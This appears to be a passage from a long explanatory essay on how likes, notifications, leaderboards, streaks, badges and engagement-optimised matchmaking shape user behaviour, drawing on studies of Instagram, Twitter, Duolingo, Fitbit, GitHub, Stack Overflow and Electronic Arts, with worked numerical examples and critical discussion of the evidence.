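Here *R* is the number of likes, *τ* is the gap before the post and *C* is how much effort posting costs her. The term *C*/*τ* grows when posts follow each other closely, and *R̄τ* is the reward she gave up by waiting. The model then makes three updates, using a learning rate *α* between 0 and 1:

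new *R̄* = *R̄* + *αδ*

new *P* = *P* + *α*(*τ* − previous *τ*)*δ*

average next gap = *e*^(*P* − *αR̄*), using the new values

An invented user has *C* = 4, an average reward *R̄* of 3 and *α* = 0.1. She waited three days before one post and two days before the next. If the second post gets 10 likes, *δ* is 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. Because she posted sooner and *δ* was positive, *P* falls by 0.2 and her average gap shrinks by about 20%, while *R̄* rises to 3.2. If the post gets only 4 likes, *δ* is −4 and her average gap grows by about 55%. For any given number of likes, *δ* is highest when the gap *τ* is √(*C*/*R̄*), so quadrupling the average reward halves the gap that maximises *δ*.

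Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people who had entered a photography contest in 2014. Because some people use Instagram to make money, the researchers also analysed 190,721 posts with pictures from three forums, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the model explained the timing of posts better than a fixed posting habit did for about 70% of users. Gaps between posts were about 18% shorter when a user's estimated average reward was high than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%.

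The model calculates *R̄* partly from past gaps, so the calculation itself could produce some of the relation between *R̄* and later gaps. A separate test avoids this problem by using the raw likes. In all four data sets, past likes helped to predict the next gap even after accounting for past gaps. Something else could still affect both likes and posting. For example, a person on holiday may take better pictures and have more reasons to post.

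To test for cause and effect, the researchers had 176 people use a mock social network for 25 minutes, posting memes as often as they wanted. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes. Likes can therefore affect how often people post, but the experiment was short and involved strangers, so it can't show how large the effect is over years among friends.

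Lindström and colleagues sorted users into four groups by how they learned, and one group hardly responded to likes. In both the Instagram data and the experiment, people with more followers responded less to each like, perhaps because they were used to getting likes.

### How approval teaches outrage

Likes can also influence what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software to recognise it using 26,000 labelled tweets, then ran the software on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were generally less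 political, had tweeted about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane.

When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares, she expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day she tweeted. The analysis controlled for her number of followers, how much she tweeted, her outrage over the past week and the feedback on her other tweets. The effect is small, but Brady and colleagues suggest that it could add up over time, or be larger for politicians whose feedback sometimes rises much more than twofold. It was weaker among people who had used Twitter longer, who may already have learned what their followers like, or the effect may wear off.

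In two experiments with 120 participants each, people repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post to a simulated network. When outraged tweets brought more likes, participants chose them increasingly often over thirty rounds. For half the participants in the second experiment, neutral tweets brought more likes, and they learned to choose those instead. Because participants had an incentive to collect likes, the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but they don't measure how much people care about pleasing it.

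Users learn from likes to post whatever their audience approves of. Outrage tends to draw a lot of engagement on Twitter, and Milli and colleagues found that the platform's ranking picked angrier tweets than a chronological feed did. Brady and colleagues argue that because a feed algorithm determines how many people see each post, it can lead people to express more outrage without anyone intending it. This is an inference, because their study didn't vary the ranking.

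Users also imitated the people around them. Those in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on the feedback they got. Expressing outrage doesn't necessarily mean feeling it. In a follow-up, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets. Readers thought the tweeters were angrier than the tweeters reported being.

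### Visible counts and hidden likes

Readers can also see from a like count what other people approve of. This is a form of social proof, the tendency to follow what others do. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, compared the influence of social proof with that of a post's position. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and asked which they would like to read more about. Different participants saw the same posts in different positions, and only some saw the numbers of upvotes and comments.

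Moving a post from the top of the feed to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, although only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices. Upvote and comment counts had no significant effect on the choices, or on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the posts were. This suggests that the platform's control over position matters more than the approval it displays. But all fifty posts were already popular, so participants may have learned little from the counts, which might have mattered more if a post with a count of 3 had appeared beside one with 3,000.

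Instagram's trials of hidden like counts, announced in 2019, were far larger. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the aim was to "depressurize Instagram", especially for young people. Users could still see like counts on their own posts but not on other people's. Internal results became public after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company documents. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, reproduces the results. The table gives average answers from younger Instagram users after seven weeks, with about 2,700 people in each group. Higher numbers mean "more", "easier" or "better".

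| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

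With like counts hidden, young people compared likes a little less and approved of the feature a little more, but felt no better when they looked at their feeds. Older users felt slightly worse after three weeks, but not after seven. The paper's summary reports positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but its tables show that teenagers thought the change was good for them, which is weaker evidence. In a smaller test on Facebook in Australia, general well-being was also almost the same with and without visible counts.

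The trial left most of the reward in place because users could still see their own likes. By Lindström and colleagues' account, they had nearly as much reason to post as before, and the number of posts did not change detectably. Hiding like counts mainly spared users from having others see them. One participant said, "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped." The artist Ben Grosser objects in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Instagram still showed comment, view and follower counts, so people could keep comparing those.

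The averages could also hide a benefit for teenagers whose posts get few likes, since they would gain most if nobody else could see the number. The psychologist Choukas-Bradley told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that comparing yourself with others is associated with body dissatisfaction, depressive symptoms and disordered eating, particularly among girls and young women. She thought hiding other people's likes was a step in the right direction. Those associations can't show how much hiding a count would help, and the survey results don't include separate figures for teenagers who get the fewest likes.

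When Instagram hid like counts in a trial, likes fell by 1.2% across all users in the trial, comments by 2.1%, the number of accounts people followed by 1.0%, and revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points for revenue. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended a launch but called it "a judgment call". In May 2021 Instagram left counts visible by default and let users hide them. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the change had affected people's feelings and use much less than the company had expected, and that opinions about it were sharply divided.

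### Notifications

A like can bring a user back to an app only if the user knows about it. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes notifications as one of the most powerful tools for bringing people back, and says machine-learning models determine who gets one, when, and what it contains. According to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, an AI system selects notifications about suggested content, new accounts to follow and the activity of a user's connections, but not those about messages and comments.

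According to Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022), Instagram's older models estimated how likely a user was to click on a notification. But a click doesn't show that the notification caused the visit. Suppose Anna opens Instagram every evening and clicks on 60% of her notifications, while Ben opens it on 10% of days without a notification and 30% of days with one. A click model would rank Anna above Ben, although notifying her gains the company nothing and notifying Ben triples the chance that he will visit.

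Meta (2022) ran an experiment on its daily digest of stories, the short posts that disappear after a day. The software randomly chose whether to send each digest that was due. Engineers then trained a neural network on the results to predict how much sending a digest would change each user's behaviour. A company that can predict this can send fewer notifications and lose little engagement. Meta's 2025 framework, which favours variety, reduced the number of notifications and increased engagement.

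Notifications can also arrive in batches. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways: as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

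People who got their notifications in three batches a day reported less stress than the group with ordinary notifications (2.42 versus 2.81 on a seven-point scale), better concentration and better moods. They unlocked their phones an average of 37 times, compared with 57 in the ordinary group. They also worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise changed little. People who got no notifications at all were more anxious than the ordinary group and no less stressed.

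These results are promising but may not hold up. The researchers compared more than two dozen measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely, and left out the 31% of participants who completed too few surveys. Batching had no detectable effect on whether people felt they used their phones too much. The app also delayed notifications of every kind, so the trial can't separate the effect of delaying likes from that of delaying work email.

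### The slot-machine comparison

Critics often liken social media to slot machines. Fitz and colleagues make this comparison, arguing that notifications exploit a bias towards variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably. They cite classic experiments in which rewards at unpredictable intervals were especially good at keeping a behaviour going. Checking for likes resembles playing a slot machine in some ways. It takes a second, it sometimes turns up something good, and a disappointed user can try again at once.

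Likes arrive whether or not the user is looking, so checking ten times an hour brings no more of them than checking once. A gambler who plays twice as often, by contrast, can expect twice as many wins, but pays for each attempt. Posting is more like gambling because each new post can bring new likes, but it is much slower. The eight-hour difference that Lindström and colleagues found implies typical gaps of almost two days between Instagram posts, while a slot machine is ready again within seconds.

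The evidence on likes doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability either. In the meme experiment, posts got between 0 and 9 likes in one condition and between 10 and 19 in the other, with every number in the range equally likely, so likes were equally unpredictable in both and only the average differed. Lindström and colleagues state that their data don't show whether intense use is addictive. Brady and colleagues found that people expressed more outrage after getting more feedback for it than usual, which suggests that pleasant surprises affect learning, but their analysis doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a larger reward.

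The batching trial comes closer to testing the slot-machine account, because batches arrive at known times. If unpredictable timing were the main problem, hourly delivery should have helped almost as much as delivery three times a day, yet it made little difference. A simpler explanation is that three interruptions a day are less tiring than one every hour. The result doesn't rule out the slot-machine account, since people still couldn't predict what each batch would contain. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups the same average number of likes, steady for one group and erratic for the other, and compare how often each group posted and checked their phones.

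## Leaderboards, streaks and badges

Unlike likes, which depend on how other people react, leaderboards, streaks and badges follow fixed rules, so a user can work out what she has to do to earn or keep one. Each creates a different incentive. A user's place on a leaderboard depends on other people's effort as well as her own. A streak counts consecutive days of activity and returns to zero after a missed day, so the longer it gets, the more she loses by missing one. A badge gives people a reason to speed up until they reach a threshold, but no reason to continue afterwards.

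### How a weekly league works

Suppose a language app puts six learners in a league for a week and gives them 10 points a lesson. On Sunday at midnight it promotes the top two to a higher league and demotes the bottom two to a lower one.

| Learner | Planned points | Points after a race on Sunday | Points if everyone does twice as much as planned | Result in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
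| Mara | 300 | 300 | 600 | Promoted |
| Tom | 240 | 240 | 480 | Promoted |
| Priya | 200 | 200 | 400 | Stays |
| Leo | 150 | 190 | 300 | Stays |
| Nina | 140 | 180 | 280 | Demoted |
| Omar | 60 | 60 | 120 | Demoted |

On Sunday evening Nina sees that she is 10 points behind Leo and does two more lessons, which takes her to 160. Leo notices and does two as well. Each of them does two more before midnight, making eight extra lessons between them, and Nina still goes down. If all six learners double their work, nobody's place changes either.

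The extra lessons can still be useful even if they don't improve a learner's rank. If Nina learned forty new words on Sunday evening, she is better off even though she lost. But she gained very little if she repeated the easiest lesson in the course four times because it was the quickest way to get points.

The league demotes two people however hard everyone works. If the app had instead let everyone with at least 100 points stay, Nina would have been safe by Friday and would have had no reason to race Leo.

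After a promotion, users also have to do more work to keep their place. The following week, Mara competes with people who won promotion from other groups. If she needs 320 points to avoid demotion there, another 300-point week like the one that got her promoted will send her back down.

### Duolingo's leagues

Duolingo introduced leagues when its growth was slowing. Jorge Mazal, its former head of product, writes in *How Duolingo reignited user growth* that by mid-2018 the number of daily users was growing by less than 10% a year. His team first copied a feature from the puzzle game Gardenscapes, limiting learners' chances to answer before they had to restart a lesson. It had no effect on retention. Mazal thinks this was because each move in the game calls for strategy, whereas a learner mostly either knows the answer or doesn't.

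The team then used the company's records to decide which group of users to focus on. They simulated improving several rates, such as the share of new users who came back the next day, by 2% every quarter for three years. In the simulation, improving the return rate of current users, meaning people who had been active that day and at least once in the previous six days, had five times as much effect on the number of daily users as improving the next best rate. Duolingo set up a new team to raise that rate, and leagues were the new team's first success.

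Duolingo already had a leaderboard for competing with friends, but it did little. Mazal had worked on FarmVille 2, a farming game, where tests supported his hunch that players care more about opponents who are as active as they are than about opponents they know. Duolingo adopted a simpler version of FarmVille 2's leagues, enrolled its users automatically and let them climb out of the first league just by studying regularly. Total learning time rose by 17%, and the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the app, five days a week, tripled.

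"Learning time" here means time spent in the app, and Mazal reports no test scores. Since the number of heavy users tripled while total time rose by 17%, a minority of users may account for much of the increase.

Some of that minority were chasing points. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) draws on 357 posts and more than 30,000 comments written on Duolingo's forums between 2012 and 2021, and on interviews with 15 users. People described repeating old stories for easy points, doing countless lessons without taking anything in, and cheating because everyone above them seemed to be cheating. One interviewee had spent many nights collecting points and ended up "seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification". This is Goodhart's law in its adversarial form, except that the measure was meant to help the people who were gaming it.

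The rules of the leagues explain part of this behaviour. Duolingo randomly assigned users to weekly groups of 30, so someone learning the Japanese alphabet could compete against someone revising French grammar, and their points counted the same. One user complained of being demoted from the top league after scoring 800 points in a week. At the time, Duolingo described a daily goal of 50 points as "extreme". A learner who met that goal every day would have earned 350 points in a week and could still have been demoted.

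The study can't show how common such behaviour is, because Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "harmful" and interviewed only people who said they had misused the game features. Even in that material, complaints about misuse made up only around 21%. Duolingo may also have changed its leagues since the study.

### Who gains from a step leaderboard

Better evidence on who gains from leaderboards comes from fitness trackers. Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel (2022), in *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity*, followed 516 students at an American university who wore Fitbit wristbands between October 2015 and September 2017. About half joined a Fitbit leaderboard, which ranked them by steps over the past seven days against people who had agreed to share their step counts. The leaderboards had no promotions or demotions, and most were small,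 with an average of 2.3 other active members.

The researchers compared how each student's steps changed after joining with how steps changed over the same weeks among students who hadn't joined. On average, joining added 370 steps a day, or 3.5%, but the effect differed greatly between students who had walked little beforehand and those who had walked a lot.

| Students, by activity before joining | Estimated change in daily steps |
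|---|---|
| Least active quarter (about 8,000 steps a day) | +1,365 |
| Middle half | +859 |
| Most active quarter (about 13,000 steps a day) | −631 |

Many researchers had expected the reverse, that competition would motivate the fit and discourage everyone else. Hydari and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whom people compare themselves with. A student who walks 8,000 steps will probably find that her friends walk more and may start to think of 10,000 as normal, while one who walks 13,000 finds that she can walk less and still be first.

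The effect of board size supports this account. The estimates imply that the most active students who weren't in first place lost about 1,000 steps a day on a board with one other active member. The loss shrinks with each extra member and disappears at about six, as larger boards are more likely to include somebody who can keep up with them. These students also did better when first place changed often. The least active students gained about 530 steps a day even in weeks when nobody was close enough to overtake them or be overtaken, so they seem to have benefited without much competition.

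The students chose whether to join a leaderboard, and some may have just decided to get fit when they joined. Hydari and colleagues found no sign that steps were already rising in the month before people joined, which makes this less likely. The study also sorted students by past activity, and those who walked unusually far before joining would probably have walked less afterwards anyway. This could account for some of the loss among the most active, but it wouldn't readily explain why the loss depended on the size of the leaderboard. A student who drops from 13,000 steps to 12,400 is still very active, so the harm to her health is probably smaller than the gain to someone who goes from 8,000 to 9,400.

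Leaderboards don't always change behaviour. In the game Quantum Moves, players help physicists by moving a simulated atom around. The leaderboard broke down during the game's launch in April 2016, when more than 150,000 people tried the game in two weeks. *Leaderboard Effects on Player Performance in a Citizen Science Game* (Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) compared new players from three six-hour periods: one with no working leaderboard, one with a list of the top five players, and one that showed each player her own rank and her nearest rivals. In these periods, 8.6%, 7.3% and 5.6% of players respectively came back after a break of at least half an hour, and the differences were not statistically significant. Solution quality did differ on ten levels, where players who saw their own rank generally did worst.

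The three periods ran consecutively over twelve days, as publicity for the game was fading, so later players may have been less keen. Players in all three periods could also see their scores and earn up to three stars a level, so they had goals even without a ranking. The result is still a reason to doubt that showing people their nearest rivals, a common remedy when top-five lists discourage them, works everywhere.

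### Why a long streak is hard to give up

League points reset every Monday, but a streak keeps growing until the learner misses a day. Missing a day erases a count of 5 if she has just begun, or 400 if she has practised for more than a year. The streak therefore gives her a growing reason to open the app, even though her 400th lesson probably teaches her no more than her fifth did. She can't recover the streak faster by working harder, because rebuilding a 400-day count takes another 400 days.

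Duolingo's staff noticed that people who reached a ten-day streak were much less likely to leave. Mazal acknowledges that much of this was selection, since keen learners are more likely to reach ten days. But retention improved when the company sent a late-evening notification to users about to lose their streaks. So did a calendar view, animations, rewards, and changes to the streak freeze, which lets users miss a day without losing their streak.

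Over four years, the return rate among current users rose by 21%, which reduced the daily loss of these users by more than 40%. For example, if 66 out of 100 had returned the next day at the start, a 21% rise would bring that to about 80, and the number who stayed away would fall from 34 to 20. The share of daily users with a streak of at least a week nearly tripled, to more than half, and the number of daily users grew 4.5-fold. Leagues, better notifications, social features and a popular TikTok account all contributed to that growth, so it is unclear from Mazal's account how much of it came from streaks.

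Experiments can separate the effect of a streak count from the motivation of the people who have one. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) ran seven studies of activities that people log. Participants were more likely to continue an activity if the log highlighted an unbroken streak than if it highlighted a broken one. This difference depended on how the log presented their record, not on what they had done. Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak as a goal in its own right.

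A broken streak can therefore drive away someone who would otherwise have continued. A Duolingo user wrote that his brother had abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. Silverman and Barasch found that a broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when they could blame something else. It discouraged them less when they could repair the streak. That supports features like the streak freeze, at least for someone who still wants to learn and has only missed a day. Someone who was practising only to protect the number may be glad to lose the streak, and repairing it would prolong the problem.

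Letting users repair a streak also changes what its length means. Mazal met a learner who boasted that he had a 1,435-day streak and had never used a freeze. His pride in never using one suggests that some of the people who care most about streaks value them less when anyone can repair them.

### When GitHub removed its streak counters

GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code, used to show each developer's current and longest streaks of daily contributions on their profile. On 19 May 2016, it removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment. It reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from over 290 million contributions, using each developer's location to determine when their day ended.

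| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on to exceed 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Share made at weekends, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

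The first two rows compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 and of 2017. The other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after.

Very long streaks became less than half as common. Days with a single contribution also became rarer, which suggests that some developers had been doing the minimum needed to keep their streaks going. Before the change, such days were most common towards the end of long streaks, where they made up more than 40% of days. Moldon and colleagues doubt that these contributions were very useful, though they did not examine the code.

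The effect on weekend work is less clear. Over a full year, the share of work done at weekends fell by only 0.09 percentage points, or 0.34 among developers with long streaks. Estimates of the sudden change at the date of the removal showed a much larger drop, of 9.9 points using one week on either side and 2.4 points using three. These estimates vary too much with the number of weeks to be a good guide to the size of the effect. It seems safe to say that some developers took more weekends off and most worked much as before.

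About 1,600 of the developers had publicly committed to writing code 100 days in a row by copying a template for the challenge. Many of them gave up as soon as GitHub's streak counters disappeared, even though they had set the goal themselves and could have kept count on paper. Others reached 100 days without the counter, but a large number of these stopped before day 105 because they saw no reason to continue once they had reached their target number.

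Developers with streaks of more than 200 days did not change their behaviour straight away. Perhaps daily work had become a habit by then, or they were counting the days themselves.

The counters may also have encouraged people to keep up with their friends. Among developers who followed each other, the correlation in having had a streak of at least 15 days was 0.055 a year after the removal, down from 0.079. But the correlation barely changed for streaks of at least eight days, which is odd if friends' counters were an important influence.

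No group of developers kept their counters, so other changes in 2016 could have contributed to these results. GitHub also continued to show a calendar shaded by daily activity, which makes gaps easy to see, so the study may understate how much a display can influence people.

### Badges and the rush to the threshold

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, relies on volunteers and gives them badges for many kinds of work. A user gets a bronze badge for her first edit to a post, silver after 80 edits and gold after 500. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) explains that the company added two more voting badges because it thought it was doing too little to encourage new users to vote on posts.

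People often work harder as they get closer to a goal. Customers with a coffee shop's loyalty card, for example, buy coffee more often as they approach the free cup. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues applied this idea to websites and called the effect "steering". In their model, each user has a preferred level of activity and dislikes departing from it. She does extra work if she values the badge more than she dislikes the departure, and she returns to her usual level once she has the badge.

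Records from Stack Overflow seemed to show just such a peak, but part of it was an illusion. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, point out that people are more likely to cross a threshold on a busy day than on a quiet one, even if they have never heard of the badge. For a high threshold and a user whose habits don't change, they prove that

expected actions on the badge day = *m* + *s*²/*m*

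where *m* is the user's average number of actions a day and *s*² is the variance, which measures how much her days differ.

An invented user casts 2 votes on nine days out of ten and 22 on the tenth, an average of 4 a day. Her busy days supply 55% of her votes, so the vote that earns the badge has a 55% chance of falling on one of them. On average, she casts 13 votes on the day she earns it, more than three times her overall daily rate. A researcher who aligned thousands of such users by the date of their badges would see voting peak sharply on that day, even though none of them had tried to earn one.

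Hoernle and colleagues then built a model that allows for this and fitted it to the records of 6,916 people who had earned the Electorate badge, which requires votes on 600 questions. About 21% voted dramatically faster before earning it and almost stopped voting afterwards. About 42% didn't change at all, and the rest fell in between. In a survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site, and 87% said they wanted to increase their knowledge. The later journal version, also called *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2022), estimates that roughly 5–30% of users respond to such rewards.

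Some users do stay more active after earning a badge. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues, 2020) covers 14,276 people who had earned the silver badge for editing. The most active of them, fewer than one in twenty, edited more as they approached the badge and kept up the higher rate for weeks. The least active soon returned to their earlier rate.

The two results may differ because people with the silver editing badge still had gold to aim for, while Electorate was the highest badge for voting. Yanovsky and colleagues mention a study of an online course in which several small badges, spread out over the course, worked better than one large one. They cite another in which students tended to drop out of e-learning systems just after answering enough questions for a badge. A programmer probably loses nothing by no longer voting after 600 questions, but a student who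 stops studying when she gets her badge may have wanted to learn the rest of the subject.

### When the score replaces the goal

Barasch, one of the two streak researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are a "win-win" because people who log an activity are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something, and the company earns money when they come back. This fits a learner who wants to practise every day and would otherwise forget. It fits less well for someone who lost interest in Spanish a year ago and still does one easy lesson every night to save a 900-day streak. If she would reject that routine on reflection, the app is using a feature that once helped her to exploit her.

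The effect of a score depends above all on how easily people can raise it without getting closer to their goal. A student who wants another thousand steps on her Fitbit mostly has to walk them. A Duolingo user could raise the score by repeating an old story, and a GitHub developer could do so by changing one line of code. People trying to walk more are therefore less likely to be misled by their score than people trying to learn.

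It also matters whether a person had the goal before seeing the display. The developers who finished their hundred days after the counters were removed had chosen that goal themselves. Many others gave up when the counters disappeared, so they seem to have adopted the goal because of the counter.

The effect of a leaderboard depends heavily on who the opponents are. On Fitbit, less active people benefited from seeing friends who did somewhat more, while very active people needed rivals who could match them. Duolingo put learners in random groups of 30, which guaranteed neither kind of opponent. The risk of demotion gives learners another reason to study more than they had planned. This is useful for those who have been neglecting the language, but a nuisance for anyone who has already done enough.

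Researchers don't know how often leaderboards, streaks and badges do harm. Al-Msallam, Xi and Hamari, in *Unethical Gamification*, reviewed 25 papers and found psychological distress in 16 of them and a loss of motivation in seven. But they chose the papers because they discussed ethical problems, and seven of the 25 were purely conceptual, so the counts are better evidence of researchers' concerns than of how often users are harmed.

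Having a choice probably helps too, though the evidence is thinner. Pak (2026), in *How Gamification Rewards Shape Motivation*, a small review of seven studies, argues that points and badges can make people feel competent but weaken their interest in the activity when they feel controlled. The Fitbit students had chosen to join a leaderboard, whereas Duolingo enrolled its users automatically. Many people on Duolingo's forums asked for a way to turn the game features off. One interviewee, a man in South Korea learning Chinese, had time to study only at weekends. Every Monday evening the app warned him that he was about to lose his streak, and he said a weekly streak would have suited him better.

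## Personalised challenges, opponents and reminders

The man in South Korea who could study only at weekends got the same Monday warning as anyone else with a streak to lose. Personalised software instead learns to predict which difficulty, opponent, reward or message will keep a particular person active at a particular moment, and gives her that one. It might have sent him nothing until Saturday. But if learners like him often gave in and did a lesson on Monday, it would have kept warning them.

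The case for personalising messages is that the same message can have opposite effects on different people. Yan's *Push Notifications* describes a test at JOOL Health, which makes a well-being app. Across all users, general tips led to more activity in the app than updates based on people's own records. But among the most active users, the updates raised activity and the tips lowered it.

### Difficulty that follows the player

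Dynamic difficulty means making a game or exercise harder or easier depending on how well the person is doing. A racing game, for instance, can slow the computer's cars when the player falls behind. According to VentureBeat's *How Duolingo uses AI in every part of its app*, Duolingo chooses the exercises in each lesson based on the words and concepts it estimates the learner needs to practise. This is meant to imitate a private tutor. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn* cites the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found that average students with a private tutor did two standard deviations better than they would have in a classroom.

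How well an app imitates a tutor depends on the goal it adjusts difficulty to meet. Suppose an app can set a learner easy, medium or hard exercises, and that at each level she has a fixed chance *c* of going on to another exercise after finishing one. At that level, she does 1/(1 − *c*) exercises on average.

| Level | Chance she does another | Exercises per session | Words remembered per exercise | Words remembered per session |
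|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 |

An algorithm that maximises the number of exercises a learner completes will choose the easy level, and one that maximises the number of words she learns will choose the medium level. Hard exercises teach her the most per attempt, but she gives up too soon to learn as many words overall. A good tutor therefore also considers whether she will keep going. An app that counts only completed exercises cannot detect that it has made them too easy without testing her memory later.

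### Pairing players to reduce churn

When the challenge comes from another person, the software can adjust it by choosing the opponent. Most online games pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that players enjoy a fair match most. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, question that assumption. Several of them worked at the games company Electronic Arts, and their method, engagement-optimised matchmaking, chooses opponents so that as few people as possible stop playing. It has three steps:

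1. A skill model estimates the probability that each player would win, draw or lose against each possible opponent.
2. A churn model predicts how likely each player is to stop after a win, a draw or a loss, given her recent results.
3. The software looks at everyone waiting for a match and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total churn.

For two players *i* and *j*, the predicted churn is

churn(*i*, *j*) = Σ P(result) × [churn of *i* after that result + churn of *j* after that result]

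where the sum runs over the possible results. The objective is to put every waiting player into one pair so that the total of churn(*i*, *j*) over all pairs is as small as possible. The method assumes that an opponent affects a player's decision to stop only through the result.

Players' risk of leaving varies a lot with their recent results. The table shows the share of players of one Electronic Arts game who stopped playing for at least seven days. W is a win, D a draw and L a loss, with the oldest result first.

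| Last three results | Churn risk |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

Players who had just won after a loss were among the least likely to leave, and were less likely to do so than players who had won three times in a row. Players who lost after two wins were almost as likely to leave as those who had lost three times in a row.

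Now suppose four people are waiting, two who lost their last two matches and two who won their last two. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the result of each possible match is certain and that the risk after LLW is 2.65%.

| Pairing | Churn risks added up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 2.65 + 5.1 + 3.7 + 4.9 | 16.35 points |
| Crossed, and the players on a losing run win | 2 × (2.65 + 4.9) | 15.1 points |
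| Crossed, and the players on a losing run lose again | 2 × (5.1 + 3.7) | 17.6 points |

Every match has a winner and a loser, so the system can't hand out more wins, but it can keep more players by arranging who wins. A win lowers the risk of leaving by 2.45 points for someone who has lost twice, but by only 1.2 points for someone who has won twice, so the system does best when it matches the two and the player on the losing run wins. Compared with pairing players who have the same recent results, this keeps one extra player for every 320 matched.

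In practice, match results are uncertain. If *q* is the chance that a player on a losing run beats her opponent, the crossed pairs total 17.6 − 2.5*q*, which is below 16.35 only when *q* is above one half. With four equally good players, *q* is one half, so the pairing makes no difference. To gain anything, the system has to find opponents whom the players on a losing run will probably beat, which makes the match less fair.

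The same calculation puts loyal players at a disadvantage. If one player will almost certainly come back whatever happens and the other will quit after a loss, the total risk of quitting is lowest when the loyal player loses.

### How much the simulation shows

Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. They fitted their models to 36.9 million one-on-one matches from the first half of 2016, drew pools of 100 to 500 simulated players and ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size. They counted players as lost if they played no further match within eight hours. In pools of 500, the method kept an average of 261.19 players after a round, compared with 259.65 for random matching, 259.24 for skill-based matching and 258.21 for a version designed to lose as many players as possible. The difference in retention between the best and worst methods was therefore little more than 1%.

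The average gain over skill-based matching was 0.7% in pools of 200 or more, but skill-based matching did better in pools of 100. Chen and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% gain repeated over twenty rounds would leave 15% more players, assuming the advantage never shrinks. In the simulation, however, only about half the players stayed after a single round.

The churn table also compares different people. Players who have lost three times in a row are probably weaker on average, and weaker players may be more likely to leave whatever their last result. If so, giving them a win would keep fewer of them than we would predict from the table. This wouldn't show up in the simulation, which uses the same churn model to choose the pairs and to decide who leaves.

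The simulation also gives fair matches little opportunity to reduce churn. The paper shows that if churn depended only on the latest result, and two draws lost fewer players than a win and a loss, equal matching would be the best policy because it produces more draws. But in this game about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the difference in skill, so the simulation used a fixed draw rate. The churn model also treats a narrow defeat in the upcoming match the same as a heavy one.

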